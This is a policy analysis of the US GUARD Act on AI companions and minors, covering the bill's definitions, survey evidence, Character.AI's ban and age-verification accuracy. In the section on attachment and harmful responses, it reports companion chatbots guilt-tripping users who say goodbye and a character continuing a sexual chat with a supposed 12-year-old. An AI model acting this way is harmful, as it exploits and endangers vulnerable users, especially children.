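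| AI storyteller for a young child | Usually | Persona, if it plays a character | Depends on how it treats the child | A court would have to decide |
| Customer-service bot that responds to frustration | Depends on whether it can leave its topic | Disclosures, arguably | No, on the better reading | Almost certainly no |

Character.AI clearly fits the definition because its persistent characters often act as friends or romantic partners. A notice that the characters are invented would not exempt the company, because the definition lists "fictional character." According to Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, Juliana Peralta's family alleges that she developed an intense emotional dependency on the character Hero. The government would not need to prove such a dependency to show that Hero was a companion, because the definition is based on what the chatbot does.

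Homework help fairly clearly falls outside the definition. When a student asks an assistant to check an algebra problem, the exchange involves no affection or emotional disclosure. Because the assistant may have a name and a recognizable manner, a lawyer might argue that it is a "social entity," which the bill doesn't define. But courts usually interpret an unclear phrase in light of the words around it, and "sentient being" and "fictional character" suggest something that presents itself as a person or character. Even if the assistant did count as a social entity, explaining how to factor an equation does not simulate a relationship.

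### When a homework assistant becomes a confidant

The same assistant is much harder to classify once a teenager has spent weeks telling it about loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The disclosures are plainly emotional, and the interaction has gone on for some time. If the assistant also says it is the user's friend, as ChatGPT told Adam Raine, it has also begun to express attachment. Read literally, the definition fits this conversation about as well as it fits many on Character.AI. It fits less well if the assistant has only listened, offered practical advice and suggested talking to a parent.

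A company would argue that a few companion-like conversations don't make its product an AI companion. The bill doesn't specify how often a chatbot must behave like a companion to count as one. But the label seems to apply to the whole product, because a company must verify a new user's age when they create an account, before there is any conversation to judge. The definition also requires only "at least one" persona, which fits a service with many characters better than a single chat.

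Judging the whole product means that if ChatGPT's way of handling confidences made it a companion, a 16-year-old who wanted only algebra help would lose access too. A judge might hesitate to read the bill that way. Hawley told the committee that the bill doesn't ban chatbots altogether, and The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026) reported that it distinguishes companions from "chatbots like ChatGPT." The findings in the reported text also refer to companions where the earlier findings referred to chatbots, which suggests a narrower target.

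The ordinary meaning of "companion" might also help the company. In 2014 the Supreme Court relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" when it refused to apply a very broad definition of the term to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals to injure her husband's lover. But the GUARD Act names no exempt products, and the committee removed the word that would have made a company's purpose decisive.

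Some critics think it is a mistake to distinguish AI companions from other chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media* argues that a conversation can drift in the same way inside "any assistant a teen talks to for long enough," and that the law should cover what happens deep in a conversation, regardless of the app store label. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services, in its *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), found it "not meaningful from a policy standpoint" to separate AI companions from chatbots that people use for companionship, because in its view the risks come from technology and design features that both share. Even a supporter of the House bill, the Alliance for a Better Future, said in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026) that chatbots can be tutor, confidant, therapist and companion at the same time.

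The reported definition partly addresses this criticism because it is already based on a chatbot's behavior rather than its app-store label. But the sponsors still have to choose whether it covers ChatGPT. Excluding ChatGPT would leave the ban unable to address a case like Adam's, which helped inspire the bill, while including it as it behaved with Adam would extend the bill much further than the word "companion" suggests.

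Companies could make the choice less stark by changing their products. If an assistant responded to emotional disclosures with plain information and a hotline number, without claiming to care, the company would have a good argument that it was not simulating emotional interaction. The company might offer that version to everyone and reserve a warmer one for verified adults. The bill doesn't specify whether two versions of one assistant count as separate chatbots, though it would be strange to forbid a company from giving minors a version that fell outside the definition.

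### Tutors, games and storytellers

A history tutor that plays Abraham Lincoln has a persistent persona. Lincoln was a real person, so the persona is not obviously a "fictional character," though it is at least a fictionalized one. The tutor probably still isn't an AI companion under the bill, because a lesson on the Gettysburg Address doesn't simulate a personal relationship. It would be more likely to count as one if it remembered the student from week to week and asked how things were going at home.

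The bill's limits on who must comply may separately address Ted Cruz's concern about Texas's Alpha School. The duties apply to whoever makes a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers," while the introduced text covered anyone who owned or operated a chatbot available to individuals in the United States. A school that ran a tutor only for its own students could argue that the tutor was not publicly available, though a company selling the same tutor to families could not.

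Game characters divide in a similar way. A blacksmith who haggles over swords is a persistent fictional character, but its exchange with the player is a transaction. A traveling partner who remembers the player's confidences and falls in love over forty hours of play is much closer to a character on Character.AI. The definition has no exception for games, although a character that could not discuss anything outside its fictional world might fall under the exclusion for narrow tools.

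Other bills have had the same problem. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act* warned that a rival proposal's reference to "simulating" interpersonal interaction could cover the language app Duolingo and chatbots in video games. The GUARD Act's reported text is narrower because a chatbot must also involve affection, emotional disclosures or a persona to count as a companion.

EFF gives an example of a use that families might want, in which a parent deployed in the military sets up a persistent AI storyteller for a younger child. The storyteller would probably fall outside the definition if it were a neutral narrator, but probably not if it were a bear who greets the child by name and says it looks forward to every evening. The parent's approval would not change how the bill classified it.

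### EFF's objection to the new wording

EFF argues that the definition in the reported text is still unclear in borderline cases. It points out that customer-service systems have long responded to frustration with empathy, including when people ran them. EFF says that as chatbots become more emotionally responsive, a bot that tries to empathize with an angry customer could count as an AI companion.

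The best reply to EFF is that its customer-service example is weak under the full definition. EFF quoted the phrases about emotional disclosures and a persistent persona, but left out the requirement that the chatbot simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and the words about holding itself out as a being or character. Suppose a customer writes that they are furious because a package is three weeks late, and the bot apologizes and arranges a refund. The anger may count as an emotional disclosure, but an apology and a refund do little to simulate a relationship. Many such bots would also be too narrow to count as AI chatbots at all.

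EFF has a stronger point about products between a help desk and Character.AI. An AI fitness coach that checks in every morning, remembers the user's disappointments and tells the user it is proud of them shows something like affection over a long period. So does a language tutor that chats about the student's day. A court could treat either one as a friendly tool or a specialized companion, and the bill gives little guidance. A company facing that uncertainty might exclude minors, as EFF predicts, even if it would have won in court.

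Clearer drafting could remove some of the doubt. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) recommends separate definitions for companions and general-purpose chatbots, with explicit exceptions. It praises the SAFE BOTS Act, a House bill, for exempting retail sites' shopping assistants, and the revised CHAT Act for sorting chatbots into tiers. The GUARD Act's sponsors could easily accept an exception for retail bots, because they have never suggested that those bots are the problem, but it would not clarify the status of chatbots that act as coaches or confidants. A clause specifying how much companion-like behavior makes a general assistant a companion would help more, but the sponsors would have to say openly whether they mean to include ChatGPT.

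The Attorney General could issue regulations to carry out the age checks and the ban, and might use them to explain the definition. But under the reported text, a regulation could not cover AI systems outside the bill's scope or impose a requirement that the bill does not expressly authorize. Judges would not have to accept the Attorney General's reading, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes. Companies might well have to decide which of their products are companions before any regulation or ruling exists to guide them.

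## Whether minors should be barred from AI companions

Section 6 of the bill would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. Under the text that the U.S. Senate printed in May, if a company's age check "determines that an individual is a minor," the company must keep that person off every companion it offers to the public. The duty falls only on the company, and the bill has no penalty for a child who uses one or a parent who allows it.

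The bill treats a 17-year-old the same as a seven-year-old. Parents cannot consent to an exception, and companions that provide therapy or teach are not exempt. Hawley said at the markup that the bill would not affect schools using chatbots for education, according to the education news outlet K-12 Dive. A tutor that a school offers only to its own students may fall outside the bill even without an exemption, but Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center told the outlet that tutoring bots with a persona could be a "gray area." Washington and Oregon avoided this problem by expressly exempting educational tools in their companion laws this year.

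### The argument for a ban

The case for section 6 depends on four claims:

1. Many minors use AI companions.
2. Companions encourage attachment and sometimes give harmful responses.
3. Minors are less able than adults to resist them.
4. Safeguards and parental controls do not protect minors well enough.

Even if all four are true, a ban is justified only if it prevents more harm than it causes. The evidence on both kinds of harm is thin, so the decision depends heavily on who should bear the risk of a mistake. Supporters can reasonably argue that a suicide is irreversible, while a teenager who misses out on a companion can start using one at 18. This argument is weaker when a teenager needs help now and has nobody else to ask.

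### How many minors use companions

The most widely quoted figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey covered a nationally representative sample of 1,060 teenagers and defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want." ChatGPT counted if a teenager used it that way, but the instructions excluded homework helpers. The examples that teenagers saw, which report co-author Robb later presented, included chatting about their day and role-playing with characters from a favorite show. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary from California's school boards association, breaks down how often teenagers used companions.

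Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) instead asked teenagers what they had used chatbots for. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a similar survey by The Rithm Project. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the most recent of these surveys, covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17.

| Survey | Group | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
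| CSBA on Common Sense Media, April–May 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Same survey | Ages 13–17 | Use one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Same survey | Ages 13–17 | Use one daily | 13% |
| Pew Research Center, September–October 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| Same survey | Ages 13–17 | Ever used one for emotional support or advice | 12% |
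| The Rithm Project, cited by Hopelab | Teenagers | Use AI for personal and relational support | 18% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | AI users aged 9–17 | Ever used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% |
| Same survey | AI users aged 9–17 | Do so at least weekly | 13% |

The gap between 72 percent and 12 percent is probably mostly due to differences in the survey questions. A teenager who once asked a chatbot character for a joke might count as a companion user but would not have sought emotional support. Even 12 percent of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17 is about 2.5 million people, so by either survey, many minors use chatbots in the ways that worry the bill's supporters.

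It is less clear how many of them use products the bill would cover. In the 2026 survey, 40 percent of children named ChatGPT as the AI they used most, and no dedicated companion app appeared among the leading answers. If children mostly confide in ChatGPT, a ban that excluded it would miss much of the behavior the ban was meant to stop.

### Attachment and harmful responses

Some companion apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analyzed 1,200 goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps. He found emotional manipulation in 37.4 percent of the responses, including guilt and suggestions that the user could not go, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). A follow-up experiment, which can show cause and effect, found that these tactics increased engagement after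 a goodbye by up to 14 times. But the participants were adults, and staying longer in a chat does not by itself show harm.

Companies also contact users who have left. Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI, a small Paris-based companion app, told the Bureau that he had automated emails to users who had been silent for several days. One sample read, "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes a similar practice, in which users get emails from new characters to draw them into more conversations.

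The evidence of harmful responses comes partly from tests. Common Sense Media repeatedly got Character.AI to give advice that could have led directly to harm if followed. Its testers also saw some positive behavior, but no experience they considered "exclusively beneficial." *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post by Brinsa on a personal blog, describes a test in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old. A character who claimed to be 21 continued a sexual exchange and told the supposed child that "no one can see us."

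Surveys show ordinary use better than tests do. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17 percent of children who had used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age, and 8 percent said this had happened more than once. In the 2025 survey, 34 percent of teenagers who used companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. The questions are too different to show that companions are twice as bad as other chatbots, and some of these incidents may have been minor. But the surveys suggest that ordinary users get bad responses too, not just testers.

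### Loneliness, dependence and age

Mitch Prinstein argued to the Senate that teenagers are more sensitive to social feedback and have less self-control. This developmental argument is the main reason to think minors are especially vulnerable. Survey findings about loneliness are consistent with it but add little.

In the 2026 survey, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower, averaging 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI. Common Sense Media warned that one survey cannot determine whether AI makes children lonelier, lonely children use more AI, or something else explains both. The survey's definition of AI also included search summaries and homework help, so these findings are not specifically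 about companions.

The figures on dependence have the same problem. Among daily users, 42 percent said a month without AI would be hard, but some of them may have been thinking of using it for homework rather than companionship.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) looked more closely at companions through 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from someone aged 13 to 17. One user described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another had a panic attack when the site went down. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real. But some users described benefits, including one who practiced romantic conversations with a chatbot and then told a crush how they felt.

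The researchers searched for posts with words related to attachment, distress and overuse, so the posts are good evidence of what dependence can feel like but not of how common it is. The researchers could not verify anyone's age, and posts like these cannot establish cause, even when the writer is certain of it.

A study that followed the same children over time could show whether loneliness usually came before or after heavy use of companions. A randomized trial would give better evidence of cause. Giving companions to lonely 13-year-olds for an experiment would be hard to justify, but researchers could ask a random half of a group of existing users to stop for a month.

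None of these studies supports a sharp line at 18. The Bureau cites a 2025 British survey in which 17 percent of people aged 18 to 24 had felt dependent on a companion, so the problem continues into adulthood. ITIF objects that a blanket ban ignores differences between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, or between two 16-year-olds. Any single cutoff ignores such differences, and 18 has the practical advantage of being the usual age of adulthood. A ban for under-16s would have covered the three Character.AI users whose families' cases helped inspire the bill, but not Adam Raine, who was 16.

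### Whether safeguards are enough

Character.AI decided that filtering bad responses was not enough. When it announced an end to open-ended chat for minors, it cited questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly," K-12 Dive reported. The company attributed those questions to regulators and news reports, and it was facing several lawsuits at the time, so the statement was not quite an admission. But it had already tried parental controls and stricter filters, according to The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026).

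Parental controls work best when parents know what is happening. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 44 percent of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely. Among children who had seen something inappropriate from a chatbot, only a third told a trusted adult. Automatic warnings could help, but Brinsa describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate.

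Opponents of the ban want better safeguards. In its August paper, ITIF recommended stronger parental controls and specific measures for conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 19, 2026, with filters for content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders. OpenAI automatically gives a teen account to registered users its system detects as under 18, according to Koh (2026) in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*.

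It is too early to know how well this version works. Past failures are a good reason to distrust a company's promises, but they do not prove that a safe companion for teenagers is impossible. Section 6 would make no exception for one, however well it performed in tests. Washington State took a less restrictive approach, requiring "reasonable measures" to keep companions from producing sexually explicit content or forming prolonged emotional relationships with minors.

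### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI announced its ban on October 29, 2025, the day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act. It promised to remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune. Until then, the company limited users it identified as minors to two hours of chat a day, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

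Minors could still reread their old chats and make videos with characters. The company also introduced Stories, a visual format in which users choose how the plot develops, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. The ban therefore removed something similar to what section 6 would, since a story with a few choices is much less like a relationship than an open-ended chat is. The main difference is that only one company adopted the ban.

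Age limits were difficult to enforce from the beginning. Character.AI first estimated users' ages partly from the characters they chose. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reported that the company planned to combine its own tools with those of Persona, an identity-verification firm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks the day after the announcement. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* criticized the company for enforcing age limits weakly and noted that users could easily sign up with a false age.

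The company introduced age checks in Australia only in early 2026, after the online safety regulator, eSafety, demanded information about its safeguards. Australian minors who had entered an adult's birth date could probably have kept chatting for some time after the November deadline.

Evidence of how teenagers responded to the ban is mostly anecdotal. Some welcomed it. *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes a self-described teenager on Reddit who was angry about the ban but also happy because "my addiction might be over finally." The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that others asked for alternatives, and that developers of smaller apps went to Reddit to recruit them.

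Some of those apps were much less careful. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI and described his core users as "16 to 25, give or take." Minh Luong's OpenCharacter let users connect AI models without safety guardrails. He gained his first 10,000 users mainly by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Seewa AI told users their conversations were encrypted and private, but Campo could read them all.

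These interviews are good evidence that some users moved to worse products. They cannot show how many minors moved, how many stopped using AI companions, or how many stayed on Character.AI by lying about their age. Luong, for example, said his users skewed young but collected no data on their ages.

Character.AI is now bankrupt, according to Dupré's October 2026 report, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. The company had also faced years of litigation and lost its founders to Google, so the ban was not necessarily the cause. One bidder has offered $10 million for assets that include the app and the records of users' conversations, according to Brinsa. Whoever acquires the company's usage records may be the only one able to work out how many minors the ban kept away.

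### What isolated teenagers would lose

EFF argues that a family might reasonably want a companion to help an isolated teenager practice social interaction. Common Sense Media found that among young AI users who had trouble making friends, 47 percent had practiced conversations or social skills with AI and 48 percent had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Among those who made friends easily, the figures were 37 and 31 percent. A ban would probably most affect lonely children, the group that both its supporters and its critics are most concerned about.

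Teenagers who were never in distress lose something too. Researchers who had studied young people on Character.AI wrote in The Week that its ban had also stopped creative, playful and emotionally expressive experiments. Some of the Reddit users in a study by Namvarpour and colleagues accepted limits on sexual content but thought it was excessive to remove comfort and creative writing as well. One minor said the app had helped them manage their mental health until the age restriction ended their access.

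Feeling better after a conversation is a benefit, but weak evidence of lasting improvement. Prinstein's concern about agreeable chatbots also applies to using them for social practice. ITIF says companions can serve as therapists, tutors and coaches, but its critique of the bill gives no evidence that they do these jobs well.

Most children also have someone else to talk to. When asked whom they would approach first about their feelings, 56 percent chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14 percent chose a chatbot, and some of them might not confide in anyone if they lost access to it.

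The bill could do more for these children without giving up the ban. It would freeze every existing companion account on the day it took effect, until the user proved to be an adult. Companies would have 180 days to prepare, but they would not have to warn minors, reduce their access gradually or direct them to other help. Character.AI at least gave its users about four weeks with limited access. The sponsors could require a similar transition and exempt therapeutic tools shown to work in clinical trials with minors.

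### Whether parents should decide

ITIF argues that parents should be able to adapt technology use to each child's needs and allow more independence as the child gets older. The competing bill from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz takes this approach through family accounts. Section 6 of the GUARD Act gives parents who want their teenagers to use companions no procedure for getting permission. This is a stronger restriction than the "significant hurdles" EFF says those parents would face.

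A parent could still pass the age check and hand the phone to their child. The bill would not punish the parent, and the company's duty under section 6 begins only when its age check identifies a minor. But the child would then be using a product meant for adults, probably with fewer protections than a supervised teen account, which the ban could make unavailable.

The best reason to override parents is that they may have no good way to judge the product. A parent can watch a film before deciding whether a child should see it, but a companion's behavior depends on what the child tells it over weeks of private conversation. Parents who set limits can still miss what matters, as Jane Doe's family did. Federal law bars stores from selling cigarettes to anyone under 21, even if their parents approve. But the evidence of harm is far stronger for cigarettes, so the comparison supports overriding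 parents in principle more than it supports doing so for AI companions.

Requiring parental consent would also shut out some of the teenagers who most want a companion. Namvarpour and colleagues found that part of the appeal was getting support without first asking permission or telling another person. A teenager who is questioning their gender or having problems with a parent could lose access under a consent rule, just as they would under a ban. Age tiers could let 16- and 17-year-olds use a restricted companion without consent, though some parents would object.

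### Moving to less careful products

Character.AI's experience suggests that some teenagers who lose a companion will look for a replacement. A law would have an advantage over one company's decision because it would apply to competitors too. HereHaven and Seewa AI would have to check ages if they offered companions to American consumers, so a company that obeyed the law would be less likely to lose users to one that only asked them to tick a box.

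Enforcing the law against small apps would be harder. The four developers the Bureau interviewed were based in France, Canada, Britain and Romania. The Attorney General could sue them in an American court, but collecting a large penalty from a one-person business abroad would take time and might not be worth the cost. Cristina López G., a former analyst at the research firm Graphika, told the Bureau that legislation can't eliminate demand, and that some users were teaching each other to build chatbots without safeguards.

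A ban can reduce harm even if some minors switch to riskier companions. Suppose it removed 100 minors from a mainstream companion and 20 of them moved to a riskier one. If the others stopped using companions and were no worse off for it, total harm would rise only if the riskier companion were more than five times as harmful per user. If 50 moved, it would only have to be more than twice as harmful. Character.AI's ban could have provided a rough estimate of how many minors move, but the public evidence consists mainly of Reddit threads and developers' guesses.

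## Who would have to prove their age, and how

Section 5 of the bill sets out how companies would identify minors in order to enforce the ban. Only people who use AI companions would have to prove that they are adults. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a recipe or a medical symptom would not, and would need an account only if the company required one.

Many descriptions of the bill give broader requirements than the current version because they follow the introduced text. That text, which the U.S. Senate published in October 2025, required an account and an age check for every AI chatbot. The committee narrowed these requirements by replacing "artificial intelligence chatbot" with "AI companion" in each one. EFF's *Tell Congress Oppose the GUARD Act*, a campaign page from before the markup, warned that the bill would make chatbots verify every user's age, which was accurate for the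 introduced text but is now out of date.

The bill requires proof of age when someone opens an account and "periodically" after that. The Record wrongly reported that users would need to submit an ID, biometrics or financial information for each conversation with an AI companion.

### Why a general assistant might check everyone anyway

The maker of a general assistant such as ChatGPT cannot be sure that its product falls outside the definition of a companion. If the company skips the age checks and a court later decides that the assistant is a companion, the company faces a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation. The company might therefore check every user's age.

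In April, EFF argued that if there is any risk that a tool counts as a companion, "the safest move is to block access entirely." The reported text makes that outcome less certain. The introduced text would have made companies check users' ages, so they would already have known which users were minors. Under the reported text, a company that wanted to block minors would first have to adopt an age check that the law might not require, and checks cost money and drive some customers away.

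The bill's criminal section gives companies another reason to check ages, because it covers every chatbot and liability depends partly on what a company knew or recklessly ignored. It does not require age checks, but a company that identifies its younger users can give them a stricter version and cite that in its defense. But this would also create records that a prosecutor could use if the stricter version failed and the company did nothing.

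OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026, although no federal law required it. So some general assistants may check ages even if the bill doesn't become law.

### From the account to the block

Under the text the U.S. Senate printed in May, anyone who wanted to use an AI companion would first need an account.

When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account. If the bill became law on December 31, 2026, the freeze would come on June 29, 2027. Account owners would have to prove they are adults to regain access. The bill makes no exception for accounts the company has already checked. Read literally, it would require a company that verified all its users in May to freeze their accounts in June and verify them again. The company could reasonably argue that it may reuse the earlier result and lift the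 freeze within seconds, but adding a sentence to the bill would settle the question.

New users would have to prove their age when they created an account, before their first conversation.

The company would then have to classify each user as a minor or an adult. Neither category covers someone who doesn't finish the check, perhaps because their camera doesn't work. In practice that person can't use the service, since an existing account stays frozen and a new one can't be opened without proof of age. The classification matters more for the ban in section 6, because once one check identifies a user as a minor, the company must block that user from all of its companions. If a company runs three companion apps and identifies a 15-year-old on one, it must block the same teenager from the other two, but the bill doesn't explain how it would recognize someone who signs up with a different email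 address.

Companies would also have to "periodically re-verify" accounts. The bill as introduced would have required them only to "periodically review" accounts, which sounds less demanding. Neither version sets an interval, though the Attorney General could probably set one by regulation. Someone who was an adult at the first check will still be one at the second, so a second check is useful mainly for catching mistakes in the first and accounts that have changed hands, and a company that only looked up its stored result would miss both.

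Companies could hire outside firms to run the checks but would remain liable for the outcome. They could not hire a firm closely affiliated with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

### The methods the bill permits

The bill lists five kinds of "reasonable age verification measure," and a company could use one or combine several.

The most familiar way to prove age is with an identity document. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes the process used by Persona, the outside firm that verifies ages for ChatGPT. The user uploads a photo of a passport or driver's license and takes a live selfie. Persona then checks the date of birth and whether the selfie matches the picture on the ID. Without the match, a 16-year-old could upload a photo of an older sister's license. The bill does not expressly require a match, but it does require a method that can determine with "reasonable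 certainty" whether the user is an adult, and an uploaded license alone does not show that the user is the person on it. The bill also accepts other identification if authentic documents back it up.

A company could instead rely on a bank or card account. In one version, the user logs in to their bank and agrees to let it tell the company only whether they are over 18. Typing in a card number is much weaker evidence of age, because a successful payment shows only that the card works, and parents can add teenagers to their credit cards. The bill accepts a bank's age information only if it comes from identification the customer gave the bank. Federal rules let banks confirm some customers' identities without seeing a document, so some adults with bank accounts might not be able to use this method.

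The next two methods move the check to the phone or computer. Apple, Google or Microsoft would examine a person's ID once and attach the result to an operating-system or app-store account. A companion app would then query the system to find out whether the account holder is an adult, so one ID check could serve many apps. A birth date that the owner typed while setting up the phone would not qualify, because the age must come from verified identification. The bill doesn't require the makers of operating systems and app stores to collect IDs or tell apps whether a user is an adult, so these methods would be available only if those companies chose to offer them.

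The last method is a catch-all, "any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether a user is an adult." The most important open question in section 5 is probably whether this method includes age estimation.

Under the bill, a company cannot verify age solely by having users tick a box or type a birth date. It also cannot treat someone as an adult because they share an internet address, a hardware identifier or another technical indicator with a known adult. People in the same house usually share an internet address, so without this rule one parent's age check could give the whole family access.

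That rule fits awkwardly with the operating-system method. An account is meant to identify a person, but when a family shares one account on a tablet, it works in practice like a hardware identifier. A 12-year-old who borrowed the tablet would pass as the parent. ITIF is right that young people can easily get around many verification methods, and getting around this one would take no technical skill.

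The committee also removed a requirement that companies put every user through every measure in their age-check process. Under the introduced text, a company that offered both a face check and an ID check would have had to make everyone take both. The reported text lets a company start with the easier check and ask for an ID only from people who fail it.

### Whether an estimate gives "reasonable certainty"

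Age estimation infers a person's likely age from their face, voice or behavior, without an identity document. Most commercial systems use faces. A company trains a model on photographs of people whose ages it knows, and the model then estimates the age of a person in a new photograph without needing to identify them.

The bill arguably doesn't allow this. The four methods it names all ultimately rely on an identity document, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. EFF evidently reads the bill this way, since it describes the checks as "tied to users' real-world identities."

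The catch-all would add little if it covered only more document checks, so the argument that it also allows age estimates seems better. The committee also relaxed the standard. The introduced text required an alternative method to determine adulthood "reliably and accurately" and prevent minors from getting access. The reported text requires reasonable certainty and lets a company combine several measures to reach it. An estimate that someone looks about 18 would probably not be enough. But a company that accepted only people who looked well over 18, and asked everyone else for an ID, would have a good case that it met the standard.

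That approach has some official support. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests such software, presented early results from six algorithms. The results suggested that face estimation with suitable thresholds might be as effective as checking the birth date on an identity document, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark coming soon*. A regulation could address the question, but judges would not have to accept its answer, as with the definition of a companion.

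### How accurate face estimates are near 18

Developers often advertise their average error. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms fresh focus on interocular distance* reported that the chief executive of Yoti, a British age-check company, had cited a NIST result of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30. That error, though impressively small, is still far too large for telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

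Companies allow for errors in age estimates by setting a cutoff above the legal age, which NIST calls a challenge age. With a challenge age of 25, anyone the software estimates to be 25 or older gets in, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. The important figures are then how many minors the software estimates to be 25 or older and how many adults it estimates to be under 25.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) measured both for NIST. By August 2025 it covered 33 algorithms, tested on millions of official photographs. The results by age come from pictures taken in US immigration offices and are averaged across both sexes and six regions of birth. At a challenge age of 25, the best algorithm let through 1.9 percent of 17-year-olds, the median was 7.8 percent, and the worst let through 52 percent. A law that allowed "face estimation" without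 setting an accuracy standard would therefore allow even the least accurate products.

The table shows the results for one of the better algorithms, from Regula.

| Actual age | Passed at challenge age 25 | Passed at challenge age 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 19 | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 3.1% |

The software is very good at keeping out 14-year-olds, but at either cutoff it also blocks at least 96 percent of 18-year-olds, who would need another way to prove their age.

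Error rates also varied by sex and region of birth. At a challenge age of 25, Regula's algorithm passed about 7 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, but only 0.3 percent of 17-year-old boys born there and none of those born in Eastern Europe. Most of the other algorithms also passed more girls than boys.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the lowest error rate at a challenge age of 25 in NIST's May 2026 results was 1.7 percent, plus or minus about one percentage point. That figure seems to be for 17-year-olds. If so, it is statistically indistinguishable from the 1.9 percent of August 2025.

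A teenager at home could use makeup, a disguise or another deliberate trick, or try again with a new picture. Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST did not test any of these. Retrying could help because estimates for the same person vary with lighting, expression and glasses. If each attempt gave a 17-year-old an independent 2.4 percent chance of getting in, five attempts would give an 11 percent chance. The true increase would be smaller, because someone who looks young in one photo usually looks young in the next, but the risk is still a good reason to limit attempts.

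Australia's government-funded Age Assurance Technology Trial reached broadly similar conclusions in its 2025 final report. It found that age checks can work but that no single method suits every service, and that age estimates based on a person's face need to be checked with a second method when they are close to an age limit.

### OpenAI's age prediction

ChatGPT estimates age differently. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time and the age the user gave. The help page also lists the general topics people discuss. Adults whom the model mistakenly moves to ChatGPT for Teens can verify their age through Persona with a selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country.

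The advantage of this approach is that most adults never have to do anything, but it mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system was labeling some adults as teenagers, and that frustrated users saw the steps needed to correct this as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI has said it defaults to the safer version when unsure of someone's age, so some of these errors are a predictable result of its policy.

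Mistaking minors for adults is a more worrying error for a ban. In March 2026, The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI's age-prediction system had done this in roughly 12 percent of cases. It also wrote that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so a 12 percent error rate would mean treating about 12 million of them as adults. The 12 percent figure may be out of date, since OpenAI has had months to improve the system. The company's help page still says age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate.

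If ChatGPT counted as a companion, this system probably could not satisfy the bill by itself. The bill would require proof of age when someone creates an account, and a new account has no history from which to predict an age. Existing accounts have a history, but a 12 percent failure rate would be hard to reconcile with reasonable certainty. OpenAI also stops predicting a user's age once the user verifies it, while the bill would require periodic checks.

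Mistakes would also have worse consequences for users under the bill. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager can keep using ChatGPT with some restrictions, but an adult who failed an AI companion's age check would lose access to it until another method confirmed their age. The check wouldn't protect a minor who passed it, though a company could still give every user the same safeguards against harmful responses.

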